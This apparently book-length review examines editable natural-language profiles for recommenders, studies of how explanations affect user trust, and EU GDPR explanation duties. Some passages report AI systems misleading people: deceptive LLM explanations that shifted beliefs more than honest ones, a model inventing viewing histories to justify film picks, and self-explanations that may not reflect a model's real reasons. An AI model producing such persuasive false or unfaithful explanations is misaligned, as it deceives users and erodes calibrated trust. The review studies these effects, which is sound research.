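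The idea of building in explanations is older than language models. In the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, developed user models that kept the evidence for each belief about a user, so the user could see where a belief came from and overrule it. Such models suited teaching programs, which often estimate what each student knows and choose exercises to match. An open learner model shows the student those estimates, perhaps as a bar for each skill, and some versions let the student challenge them. A student with a low bar for fractions can see why the program keeps setting fraction exercises.

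Later researchers turned to ordinary language because there is no list for taste in films or restaurants like the fairly settled list of skills for a school subject.

### Recommending from a written profile

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, propose two steps. Software first summarises a user's history H as a short profile P. A recommender then scores each item i from the profile alone:

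P = summarise(H)

score(i) = recommend(P, i)

The second line doesn't include the history, so anything in the user's past that affects the recommendations has to pass through a text profile the user can read. Editing the profile changes the only information about the user that the recommender uses. The profile also needs a maximum length because, although a longer one can hold more detail, fewer people will check it.

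In one invented example, a film fan's first profile includes "I don't like romantic comedies", and the system's suggestions include *The Waterboy*. The fan corrects the profile to rule out films about drunken behaviour but allow "more refined romantic comedies", and the suggestions then include *Roman Holiday*. The fan could also describe tastes they would like to develop, which a record of past viewing would not contain.

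All this depends on there being no side channel, meaning a second route by which information about the user reaches the recommender. Suppose the restaurant assistant also receives the user's last ten bookings:

score(i) = recommend(P, last ten bookings, i)

If those bookings were all at vegetarian restaurants, deleting the note may not bring back steakhouse recommendations, and the profile will no longer show why. Radlinski and colleagues mention an earlier system with this flaw. It described users' tastes in sentences, but its recommender also used numerical weights that the sentences left out. Designers can check for hidden influences like this by giving the same profile to accounts with different histories. If the recommendations differ by more than chance, the recommender is using something outside the profile.

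Closing the side channel controls what the recommender receives. It doesn't ensure that the recommender uses the profile sensibly.

### When edits move the model but not the list

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind, called UPR, in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*. One language model turns a user's reviews into a profile, and another uses the profile to predict how many stars the user would give an item. To test the effect of editing profiles, they chose 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference for a particular feature and had a language model add such a preference. Every feature they tried then appeared more in the top ten recommendations.

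*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, September 2026) repeated the work and added new tests. UPR's accuracy was close to that first reported. On Amazon film and television reviews, its root-mean-square error was 0.952 stars, against 0.944 in the original. Replacing the profiles with the users' raw reviews made the predictions only slightly better.

The edits had much less effect. Mamie and van den Bergh started with the profile of someone who likes romantic comedies, then wrote one version that added action and thrillers and another for a fan of crime stories. UPR predicted ratings for 110 titles in each genre.

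| Genre of title | Change in stars after the action edit | Change in stars after the crime edit |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | +0.186 | +0.059 |
| Action | +0.195 | +0.066 |
| Crime | +0.204 | +0.086 |

Each edit raised the scores of all three genres by about the same amount, and the differences between genres were small enough to be due to chance. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. After the crime edit, crime titles' share of the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%.

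To see why, think of a predicted rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + profile effect + item effect + interaction

Only the interaction between profile and item can rank different items first for different people, because the profile effect is the same for every item and the item effect is the same for every user. The interaction accounted for 16% of the variation in predicted ratings when UPR received descriptions of the items, and 4% when it received only titles. The profile effect accounted for nearly half in both cases. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that editing lets users control "how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

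The model's activations shifted smoothly as the profile changed from romance to crime. When the researchers steered the model directly, a probe's estimate that the profile belonged to a crime fan rose from 6% to 100%, but the average crime title moved by at most 0.2 places in a list of 330. Anyone who looked only at the probe would have thought the edit had worked. The rise in the probe's estimate was partly to be expected, because the researchers steered along the same difference between genres that the probe had been trained to detect.

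A map of the activations was misleading too. It grouped users' profiles by wording, though the groups looked like types of fan. Mamie and van den Bergh compared the groups with the genres that 1,500 users had mostly reviewed, and the match was no better than chance. Romance fans made up between 46% and 59% of every group, close to their share of all users. Two people with the same taste could end up far apart because their profiles were worded differently.

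Mamie and van den Bergh blame UPR's training. UPR learned to predict ratings for items that users had chosen and reviewed, so its training data had no examples of people paired with things they would never pick. It could do well just by learning which users give high ratings and which items receive them. In another test, the researchers hid one item a user had liked among 99 the user had never tried. UPR ranked it above about 54% of the others using titles and 51% using descriptions, where chance is 50%. Ranking by popularity scored 70%. A conventional recommender trained to rank items scored 81%, while a similar one trained to predict ratings scored 55%. This is good evidence that the training goal matters more than the use of text, although nobody has retrained UPR to rank items and tried the edits again.

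The paper still concludes, more favourably, that the profiles let users steer predictions. Mamie and van den Bergh did not repeat the original 200-user editing test, so the conflict with the 2024 result remains unresolved. Designers who offer an editable profile should measure whether edits change the order of the list, since accurate predictions and shifting activations don't show that edits have this effect.

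### Edits in a product with other sources of information

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page lists interests that users can add or remove. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe the system behind the page in *CLEAR*. Their employer, Meta, runs the system on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from a user's activity, and other software checks that past activity supports them. The user's additions and removals override later inferences.

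When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of the listed interests, they rated about 88.5% of them as accurate. They most often rejected an interest because they had watched videos on the subject without being interested in it. A person's viewing history can therefore support a listed interest that the person considers wrong.

Instagram's recommendations depend partly on the list and partly on representations in its ranking models that nobody can read. Guo and colleagues don't claim to show the system's whole internal state. By Radlinski and colleagues' standard, the unreadable representations are a large side channel. To make additions to the list affect recommendations, Meta searches for matching videos, raises their scores and reserves some of the top places for them.

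On average, 79.6% of a user's newly added interests got a matching video later the same day. In a randomised experiment, removing all the special treatment lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. Nearly half of new interests would therefore probably have got a match anyway, though the two measures differ slightly. A user who adds "painting" and sees a painting video that evening can't tell whether the edit caused it.

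An interest can reappear after a user removes it. In another experiment, ranking similar videos lower cut the reappearance of unwanted interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter. The system also credits a video to an interest if the topic matches, even if the ordinary recommender chose the video for other reasons. A label based on that match would describe the video correctly but might not explain why it was recommended.

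Viewers liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their declared interests and 9.90% of other recommendations. But they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. People don't always spend the most time on the videos they ask for, so a company that wants to maximise viewing time has a reason to keep using their behaviour alongside their declared interests.

### What does a readable profile cost?

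If readable profiles made recommendations much worse, few companies would rely on them. Tan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization*, try to reduce the cost by training a language model to write profiles that help a recommender. Their method, BLUE, has the model write several profiles from the same history and scores each in two ways:

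reward = R_emb + R_text

To compute the reward R_emb, an embedding model converts the profile to numbers. The reward is higher when these numbers are close to those for the next item the user chose and far from those for other items. For the reward R_text, the model that wrote the profile has to pick the next item from several options using only the profile. Training makes high-scoring profiles more likely, without needing an example of a perfect one.

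The table shows how often the user's next choice was among the top ten of 100 candidates. Every case used an off-the-shelf embedding model, and BLUE had been trained only on clothing.

| Data | Full history | Last 10 items | BLUE profile only | BLUE profile and last 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 17.5% | 16.8% | 26.6% | 30.6% |
| Books | 25.6% | 21.5% | 46.6% | 51.6% |
| Electronics | 20.9% | 17.7% | 25.0% | 26.7% |
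| Sports | 25.4% | 24.6% | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| Google local reviews | 24.2% | 34.2% | 36.7% | 43.6% |

The profile gave better results than the raw history on all five sets, so turning a long history into readable text can help a general-purpose embedding model. Adding the last ten items improved the results by a further 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, but those items affect the results without going through the profile. A system that decides from the profile alone has to leave them out and lose that improvement, which is small for sports equipment.

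Readable profiles seem to lose more accuracy in other comparisons. Tan and colleagues also trained the embedding model for each type of data and compared BLUE with specialised recommenders whose user representations are unreadable. Even with the last ten items included, BLUE found the next choice 52.4% of the time on average, against 57.9% for the best of these recommenders. The two were about equal on a measure that gives more credit for placing the item near the top. In a separate test, a language model predicting users' star ratings was off by 1.5 to 1.8 stars on average with only a BLUE profile, compared with 0.8 to 1.1 stars with the full history. The profiles may well have captured what people like but not how generously they rate it.

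Training for accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the profile makes sense to a person. When Tan and colleagues removed R_text, the recommendations were about as good as before, but the profiles became less useful for answering questions about the user. Their worked example shows how hard it can be to judge a profile by reading it. According to the main text, BLUE identified a customer's taste for practical workwear, but according to the caption, it identified an interest in children's clothes. Tan and colleagues report no test in which users edited their profiles, so BLUE could have the same problem as UPR.

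### Stable rules or free-form profiles?

A user may be unable to predict what a change of wording will do, even if the recommender responds to edits. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, consider this prediction essential. They argue that people come to understand a system by acting on it and learning what their actions do. An explainable system therefore needs a few stable things that people can change, with effects they can check. A conversation about a decision doesn't provide this, even if it sounds sensible.

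Their main example is a clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses a score in which each item is 1 if true and 0 if false:

score = 1.0 × (abnormal heart tracing) + 1.0 × (raised troponin) + 0.5 × (over 65) − 1.0 × (clear non-cardiac cause)

A patient with a score of at least 2 goes to the specialist. A patient over 65 with an abnormal tracing scores 1.5 and waits. If a blood test then shows raised troponin, a protein detectable after heart damage, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient goes to the specialist. Anyone in the clinic can work out what would reverse the decision.

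The clinic then adds a chatbot. A doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed to normal, and the chatbot answers, "It depends on the overall picture". Its advice might be good, but nothing ties its next recommendation to the reasons it has just given, so the doctor can't use those reasons to predict what it will do.

Pafla and colleagues wrote both scenes and ran no experiment, so the example illustrates their argument but doesn't test it. The findings on UPR support part of their argument. UPR's profile was readable and editable, but the edits didn't have the effect a user would expect.

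The case for fixed rules is weaker when people's needs don't fit the available fields. A "vegetarian: yes or no" setting can't record that the user wants a steakhouse when booking for guests. Radlinski and colleagues describe a film fan who likes hopeful science fiction but not dystopias, "especially at the end of the week". The fan can type that into a profile in seconds, whereas a form would need new fields for mood and day. Designers could keep adding fields, but eventually the form would be harder to review than a paragraph. A simple rule can be clear and still wrong if whoever wrote it left out something important.

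Pafla and colleagues recognise some of this. They warn that fixed categories can outlast the situations they were made for, and they aim their criticism mainly at open-ended chat. They see promise in larger models with editable intermediate records.

One compromise is to have a language model turn what the user types into settings, which ordinary code then applies. If the user writes "I don't eat meat, but ignore that when I'm booking for other people", the model could propose two settings, "diet: vegetarian" and "applies to: my own meals". Once the user confirms them, the code filters the restaurants. The model might still misunderstand, but the user would see the mistake before it affected a booking. Preferences that don't fit any setting would still need the model's judgement, and explaining their effect would require counterfactual tests.

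### A dashboard that rearranges itself

*Continuous Behavioral Synthesis for Adaptive Health Dashboards* (Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam, 2026) describes a prototype that combines fixed rules with a language model's judgement. It displays panels of health data, such as steps, sleep and heart rate. When the user asks for a new layout, the software describes the user's behaviour to GPT-5-mini, which chooses the panels and their order, size and style. The designers decided in advance how to interpret each signal.

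| Signal | Interpretation given to the model |
|---|---|
| Like or dislike button | The panel must appear, or must not |
| Panels at the top of the screen | The user dragged them there, so they matter most |
| Pointer resting on a panel for over half a second | The user wants more detail, so enlarge it |
| Time of day | In the morning, for example, show sleep and hide calories burned |
| Questionnaire | Fit the user's goals, stress level and preferred style |

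With each layout, the model writes a suggestion for the user, a scientific reason for the suggestion and an account of why it chose that layout. For one user, the suggestion was "Drink 250 ml, then brisk 10 min walk". Santilli and colleagues argue that the account directly captures the reasoning behind the layout, because the model produces the two in the same response. But the account is still a self-explanation, so the stated reason may not be what determined the layout.

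The software can also give the model false information about the user. It treats the top three panels as the user's priorities even if the model put them there. One 22-year-old participant never changed the layout. If this person had asked for a new layout, the software would have indicated to the model that they had dragged the top three panels into place. The model could then have explained its choice by citing a preference the user had never expressed. Recording whether the user or the model last moved each panel would fix this.

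The dislike button comes closest to the stable control that Pafla and colleagues want. In the trial, none of the four panels that users had disliked appeared in the later layouts. However, the software only instructs the model to leave them out and doesn't check the result. A line of code that deleted disliked panels would make the rule reliable and a missing panel easy to explain.

Six people used the prototype, with simulated health data. Santilli and colleagues checked whether the layouts fitted the recorded signals, but they had no control group and didn't measure whether people found the dashboard helpful or understood its reasons. They plan a longer study to find out. They also had no copies of the earlier layouts, so a large panel may have been large before the user's pointer rested on it. A counterfactual test could help settle this by comparing 50 layouts generated with the pointer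 data and 50 generated without it. At their estimate of about 0.2 cents and five to eight seconds per layout, generating all 100 would cost about 20 cents and take less than 15 minutes.

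## Do explanations lead users to trust a personalised system to the right degree?

Suppose the restaurant assistant adds a reason to its list: "I left out steakhouses because you are vegetarian." A vegetarian should be more willing to use the list, and a user who eats meat should be less willing. If the reason makes both more willing, it has persuaded them without helping them judge the list.

### How researchers measure trust

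Researchers use the word "trust" for both a feeling and a kind of behaviour. They usually measure the feeling with a questionnaire. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) used one called Trust in Automation, in which people rate their agreement with statements about a system from 1 to 5. Total scores rose with every format of explanation in the study. Researchers measure the behaviour by recording what people do. For example, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) counted how often people changed their own predictions to match a model's, and also asked them how much they trusted it.

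Neither measure shows whether the system deserves the trust. To study appropriate reliance, researchers have to know when the system is right, and then compare two rates:

r = P(user follows the system | the system is right)

w = P(user follows the system | the system is wrong)

An explanation that only persuades raises both rates. One that helps people judge widens the gap between them, r − w. If a question has two possible answers and the system is right in a share π of cases, the user ends up with the right answer in a share

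πr + (1 − π)(1 − w)

If an explanation raises users' acceptance of correct and incorrect advice equally, it will improve their answers when the system is usually right and make them worse when it is usually wrong.

People can come to trust a system more without judging it any better. In one of two studies of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that one format of explanation raised people's ratings of trust. But no format affected any measure of appropriate trust in either study. *Trust Me on This* (2026) showed people pairs of answers that a language model had generated from retrieved documents. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but people didn't always trust it more.

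### Can an empty reason raise trust?

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) takes its idea from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing. Such an empty reason is called a placebic explanation, after the placebo in medicine.

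Eiband and colleagues tested this with a mock-up of a personalised nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Trust ratings were also similar in the two groups with explanations, and mostly higher than in the group without.

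The groups were so small that a split as uneven as none against four would occur about 9% of the time by chance if placebic explanations had no effect. The placebic version also told people they would "reach the best result with the recommendation". All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so this promise may have influenced them more than the empty reason did.

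Other studies found that poor explanations can lower trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it gave none. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people distrusted a very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation it gave.

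Eiband and colleagues suggest that experiments should compare real explanations both with no explanation and with placebic ones, which give no useful information. This would separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any reason at all. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports such a comparison using chess puzzles. People did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones.

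### When more detail lowers trust

Users who ask for an explanation have often just had an unwelcome surprise. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied people in this position on an online course where students marked one another's essays and software adjusted the marks to allow for harsh and lenient markers. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to receive their final grade alone, the grade with a description of the adjustment, or the grade with the description and the original marks. The students answered four questions about how well they understood the process, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to mark fairly. The table shows average scores from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the student's own estimate.

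| Information given | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and description | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, description and original marks | 3.89 | 2.77 |

The description eliminated the gap in trust for disappointed students, but adding the original marks brought it back. The six groups averaged only about 17 students each, so the exact scores are uncertain.

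Kizilcec measured only students' opinions and didn't check whether the grades were fair. The original marks may have confused students, or they may have given some of them a good reason to doubt their grade. The same choice about how much detail to show could arise with an assistant. If a user stopped getting steakhouse recommendations, a general description of how memory works might reassure them, and the full list of notes might alarm them, but only the list would let them find the false note.

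### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured r and w directly. They gave 308 people eight difficult two-choice questions each, and showed them a reply to each question from an imaginary AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Some replies included an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer but didn't describe how the model had reached it.

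| Reply contained | Agreed with right answers (r) | Agreed with wrong answers (w) | Gap (r − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so without help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. People rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost equally, at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7, so they apparently couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones.

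Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The links were real and mostly led to accurate information, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click.

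The best display depends on how accurate the system is. With Theta right half the time, people gave the most right answers when they saw sources alone (52.6%), slightly more than with both sources and an explanation (51.5%). If the same rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, people would do better with both (74%) than with sources alone (69%). Explanations would still make people accept a larger share of the system's mistakes, but the system would make few of them.

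Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one claimed that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference. But several people described the Brazil mistake in their comments, so some were checking the reasoning.

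Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested other kinds of explanation on problems that people would struggle to check themselves. They gave school leavers eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five conditions had 25 people, who earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

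| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (r) | Accepted wrong answers (w) | Gap (r − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

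Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the reasoning and one-sided arguments mainly persuaded them. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast, because the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was just as wide with the full reasoning. People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided arguments, but each rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% is only about one standard error.

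Their main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (1 − π)w / [πr + (1 − π)w]

False trust was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with two-sided ones. These figures are high partly because half the answers were wrong. If the model had been right 90% of the time and acceptance rates had stayed the same, false trust with two-sided arguments would have been about 7%.

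The study gives stronger evidence that people can't judge how well they understand the model. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But the argument was written afterwards by a different model that hadn't helped solve the problem. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged only 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

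Deliberately false explanations can be more persuasive still. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate how true 20 headlines or trivia statements were, before and after an AI's feedback. Some people saw only a verdict of true or false, and others saw an explanation too. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than deceptive verdicts alone, and more than honest explanations did. As with the Brazil example, a visible flaw in the argument gave people some protection, because they found explanations less credible when the reasoning didn't logically support the verdict.

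### Invented reasons for film recommendations

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (September 2026), Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues measured people's opinions of the reasons given for film recommendations, since a film recommendation has no agreed right answer. Their recommender follows links between films. For example, it might go from *Interstellar*, which a user has watched, to the category "drama", and then to *Dark Water*. The recommendation is actually based on this path, which a language model can turn into a sentence.

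The researchers also asked the model for explanations without giving it the path. In one version, they told it the film's title, that the reader was an ordinary viewer, and that the goal was to make the system more transparent. They gave it no information about the viewer's tastes or how the recommender worked, so it made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. In the other versions, they gave it the viewer's real history, which let it describe the viewer accurately but not explain why the system had chosen the film.

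Each of 216 people rated eight explanations on six statements, such as "The explanation helps me understand why I saw this recommendation". The invented explanations had the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5. Those written from the viewing history scored between 3.49 and 3.57. The explanations based on the actual path had the lowest average, 3.12.

Length may account for part of the difference. The path explanations averaged about 28 words, the shortest of the 18 kinds the researchers generated, and longer explanations tended to get higher ratings. People also rated recommendations for somebody else, after reading about three films that this person had watched, so they couldn't recognise a false claim about their own taste, as a real user might.

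Users are sometimes right to give a true explanation a low rating. "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and *Dark Water* is a drama too" is a weak reason to watch *Dark Water*, a horror film. If the explanation shows that the system had little to go on, the viewer should trust the recommendation less. A company that chose explanations by their ratings would tend to replace this useful warning with a more appealing made-up reason.

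### A shop trial that changed two things at once

Companies often measure clicks instead of asking for ratings. *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-week trial by the South Korean company SK Telecom in July and August 2025. When customers saw a product chosen by a language model, with a reason, their click rate was 1.48 times that for products selected by people and 1.61 times that for products from a conventional recommender, both shown without reasons.

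The trial therefore changed both the recommender and the explanation. For the conventional recommender, the result combines two effects:

1.61 = (effect of the new recommender) × (effect of showing reasons)

The trial can't show whether the reasons raised clicks, lowered them or had no effect. If the new recommender alone would have raised clicks by 61%, the reasons had no effect. If it would have raised them by 30%, the reasons added about 24%, and if it would have doubled them, the reasons reduced clicks by about 20%.

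The new recommender may well have been better. In a separate test on Amazon grocery data, its first suggestion matched the customer's next choice 6.83% of the time, compared with 3.08% for the best conventional system. The model also made better suggestions when it wrote a reason before choosing the product. To isolate the effect of showing reasons, the company would have to generate them for every customer and show them to a random half.

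Even that trial would measure persuasion more directly than appropriate reliance. A customer may click because a reason is attractive and then find that the product doesn't suit them. Returns, or customers' ratings after using the product, would better show whether the reason had helped.

### How much personalisation do users want?

Some users may not want the system to adapt at all, however well it explains its changes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people's own ChatGPT requests and personal memories. For each request, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one reply with relevant memories in its context and one without, and people chose the reply they would rather receive. The instructions told the model to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative), when they were relevant and appropriate (ordinary), or whenever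 possible (aggressive).

| Instruction | Preferred the reply without memory | Preferred the reply with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

The difference under the ordinary instruction is too small to show a general preference either way. Ten people repeated some of their comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply only 68% of the time. The average also combines opposite results for Claude and Gemini. Under that instruction, people preferred Claude's replies with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini's without it by 59.5% to 30.7%.

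The researchers picked the 15 pairs per person in which memory made the biggest difference, so the results don't represent typical replies. They do suggest that designers should be careful about using language models as judges, because the automatic judges in the study chose replies with memory much more often than the users did. A company that relied on such judges would probably use memory too often and then have to explain adaptations that many of its customers didn't want.

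### Reactions to what a system can infer

An explanation may also reveal an inference that the user didn't expect. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that generated inferences from people's ChatGPT histories and showed them the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They were mostly curious, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

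People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they also found them surprising. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, which Monteiro and colleagues call the "creepy corner", and 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services that act on a user's behalf.

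Some inferences were wrong. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant, much as the restaurant assistant did with the co-worker's diet. Another participant objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request. People could recognise these mistakes because the inferences were about their own lives. The study was small, and its participants knew a lot about AI. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT may not have made the same ones.

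People are much worse at working out what a model could infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States four short texts each and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from each text. Every text revealed one trait. One writer mentioned that after turning 30 they got more respect from people when "driving them around", and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. On average, participants identified the revealed trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% by guessing. Only 8% identified all four. When participants rewrote the texts to hide the trait, they succeeded 28% of the time.

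The texts were artificial, and people might do better with their own messages. But if they do nearly as badly in ordinary use, they will struggle to notice when an explanation leaves out an inference. Suppose an assistant suggests cheap restaurants and says it chose them because they are nearby. If it had also inferred a low income from the user's messages, the user would have little reason to suspect it.

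### Deserved trust or persuasion?

One view is that explanations build trust where a system deserves it, because they give people something to check. This fits the findings that accurate sources were beneficial and that people agreed less with contradictory explanations. The opposing view is that fluent explanations mainly persuade. People rated explanations of right and wrong answers equally, deceptive explanations succeeded, and invented reasons for film recommendations were popular. Together, the results suggest that explanations help when people are able and willing to check them, and mostly persuade otherwise.

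Suppose a system says it left steakhouses out of a list of restaurants because the user is vegetarian. Users can easily check whether the system is right about their diet, but not whether that is why it left out the steakhouses. A vegetarian might therefore accept a list that the system chose for another reason, while a meat-eater would at least discover that the system had recorded their diet wrongly.

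The experiments that measured r and w used general questions, and the studies of personalisation measured ratings, clicks or preferences. A better test would use people's own memories, with some false notes added with their permission. Researchers would use counterfactual tests to find which notes had changed each reply. Participants would then see the reply with no reason, a placebic reason, the true reason, or a false but plausible reason, and decide whether to follow the advice. Afterwards, they would judge whether the advice had suited them.

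If true reasons widened the gap between r and w more than placebic ones did, and false reasons didn't, that would be good evidence for deserved trust. If all three kinds of reason raised both rates by similar amounts, the persuasion view would be more convincing. The test should last for weeks, since users might learn to ignore reasons that had misled them. To compare two gaps with a standard error of 5 points, researchers would need about 400 judgements for each rate, or 3,200 across the four conditions, even if every judgement were independent.

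## What does the law require designers to explain?

No EU law requires a company to explain every change in how its assistant treats a user. Several laws impose narrower duties, which depend on what the system decided, how many people use it and what kind of service it is.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the widest reach. Article 15 lets users ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not the data affected anything important. This includes the note "user is strictly vegetarian", even though software wrote it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed that the GDPR's rules on access and information apply to personal data a company generates itself. Users can also have a false note corrected or erased.

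If the company didn't collect the data from the user, it must also pass on any available information about the source, so a user could probably ask which conversation produced the note. But a company that kept no link between its notes and its chats would have nothing to pass on. It is also unclear how the right to a copy could apply to an inference that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply.

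### When the GDPR requires an explanation

A copy of the note doesn't explain the refusal to suggest a steakhouse. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions covered by Article 22. These are decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

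Most chatbot personalisation falls below this threshold. A list without steakhouses is annoying, but the user can ask again or look elsewhere, and a warmer tone or a shorter answer matters even less. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took a similar view of most targeted advertising, with exceptions such as advertising that exploits a person's known vulnerabilities. They also thought personalised prices could meet the threshold if they were high enough to shut someone out of a service.

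An assistant that turns down loan applications for a bank would clearly meet the test. Advice is harder to classify. If an assistant wrongly infers that a user is an anxious person and plays down their chest pain, the effect could be serious, but it isn't obvious that the assistant has made a decision.

Adding a human doesn't always take a system out of Article 22. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. If a landlord uses an assistant that scores applicants and nearly always follows the scores, the company that produces them might owe applicants an explanation, even though the landlord makes the final choice.

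### A phone contract for €10 a month

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case shows what such an explanation has to contain. A mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but had not explained how it arrived at her score.

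The 2019 decision became final, but the agency added nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had already done enough, so CK challenged the city's decision in court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least:

- the personal data used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
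- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the agency told her. She had good reason to check, because the information it had sent her showed a very good credit standing, although she had lost the contract because of its assessment.

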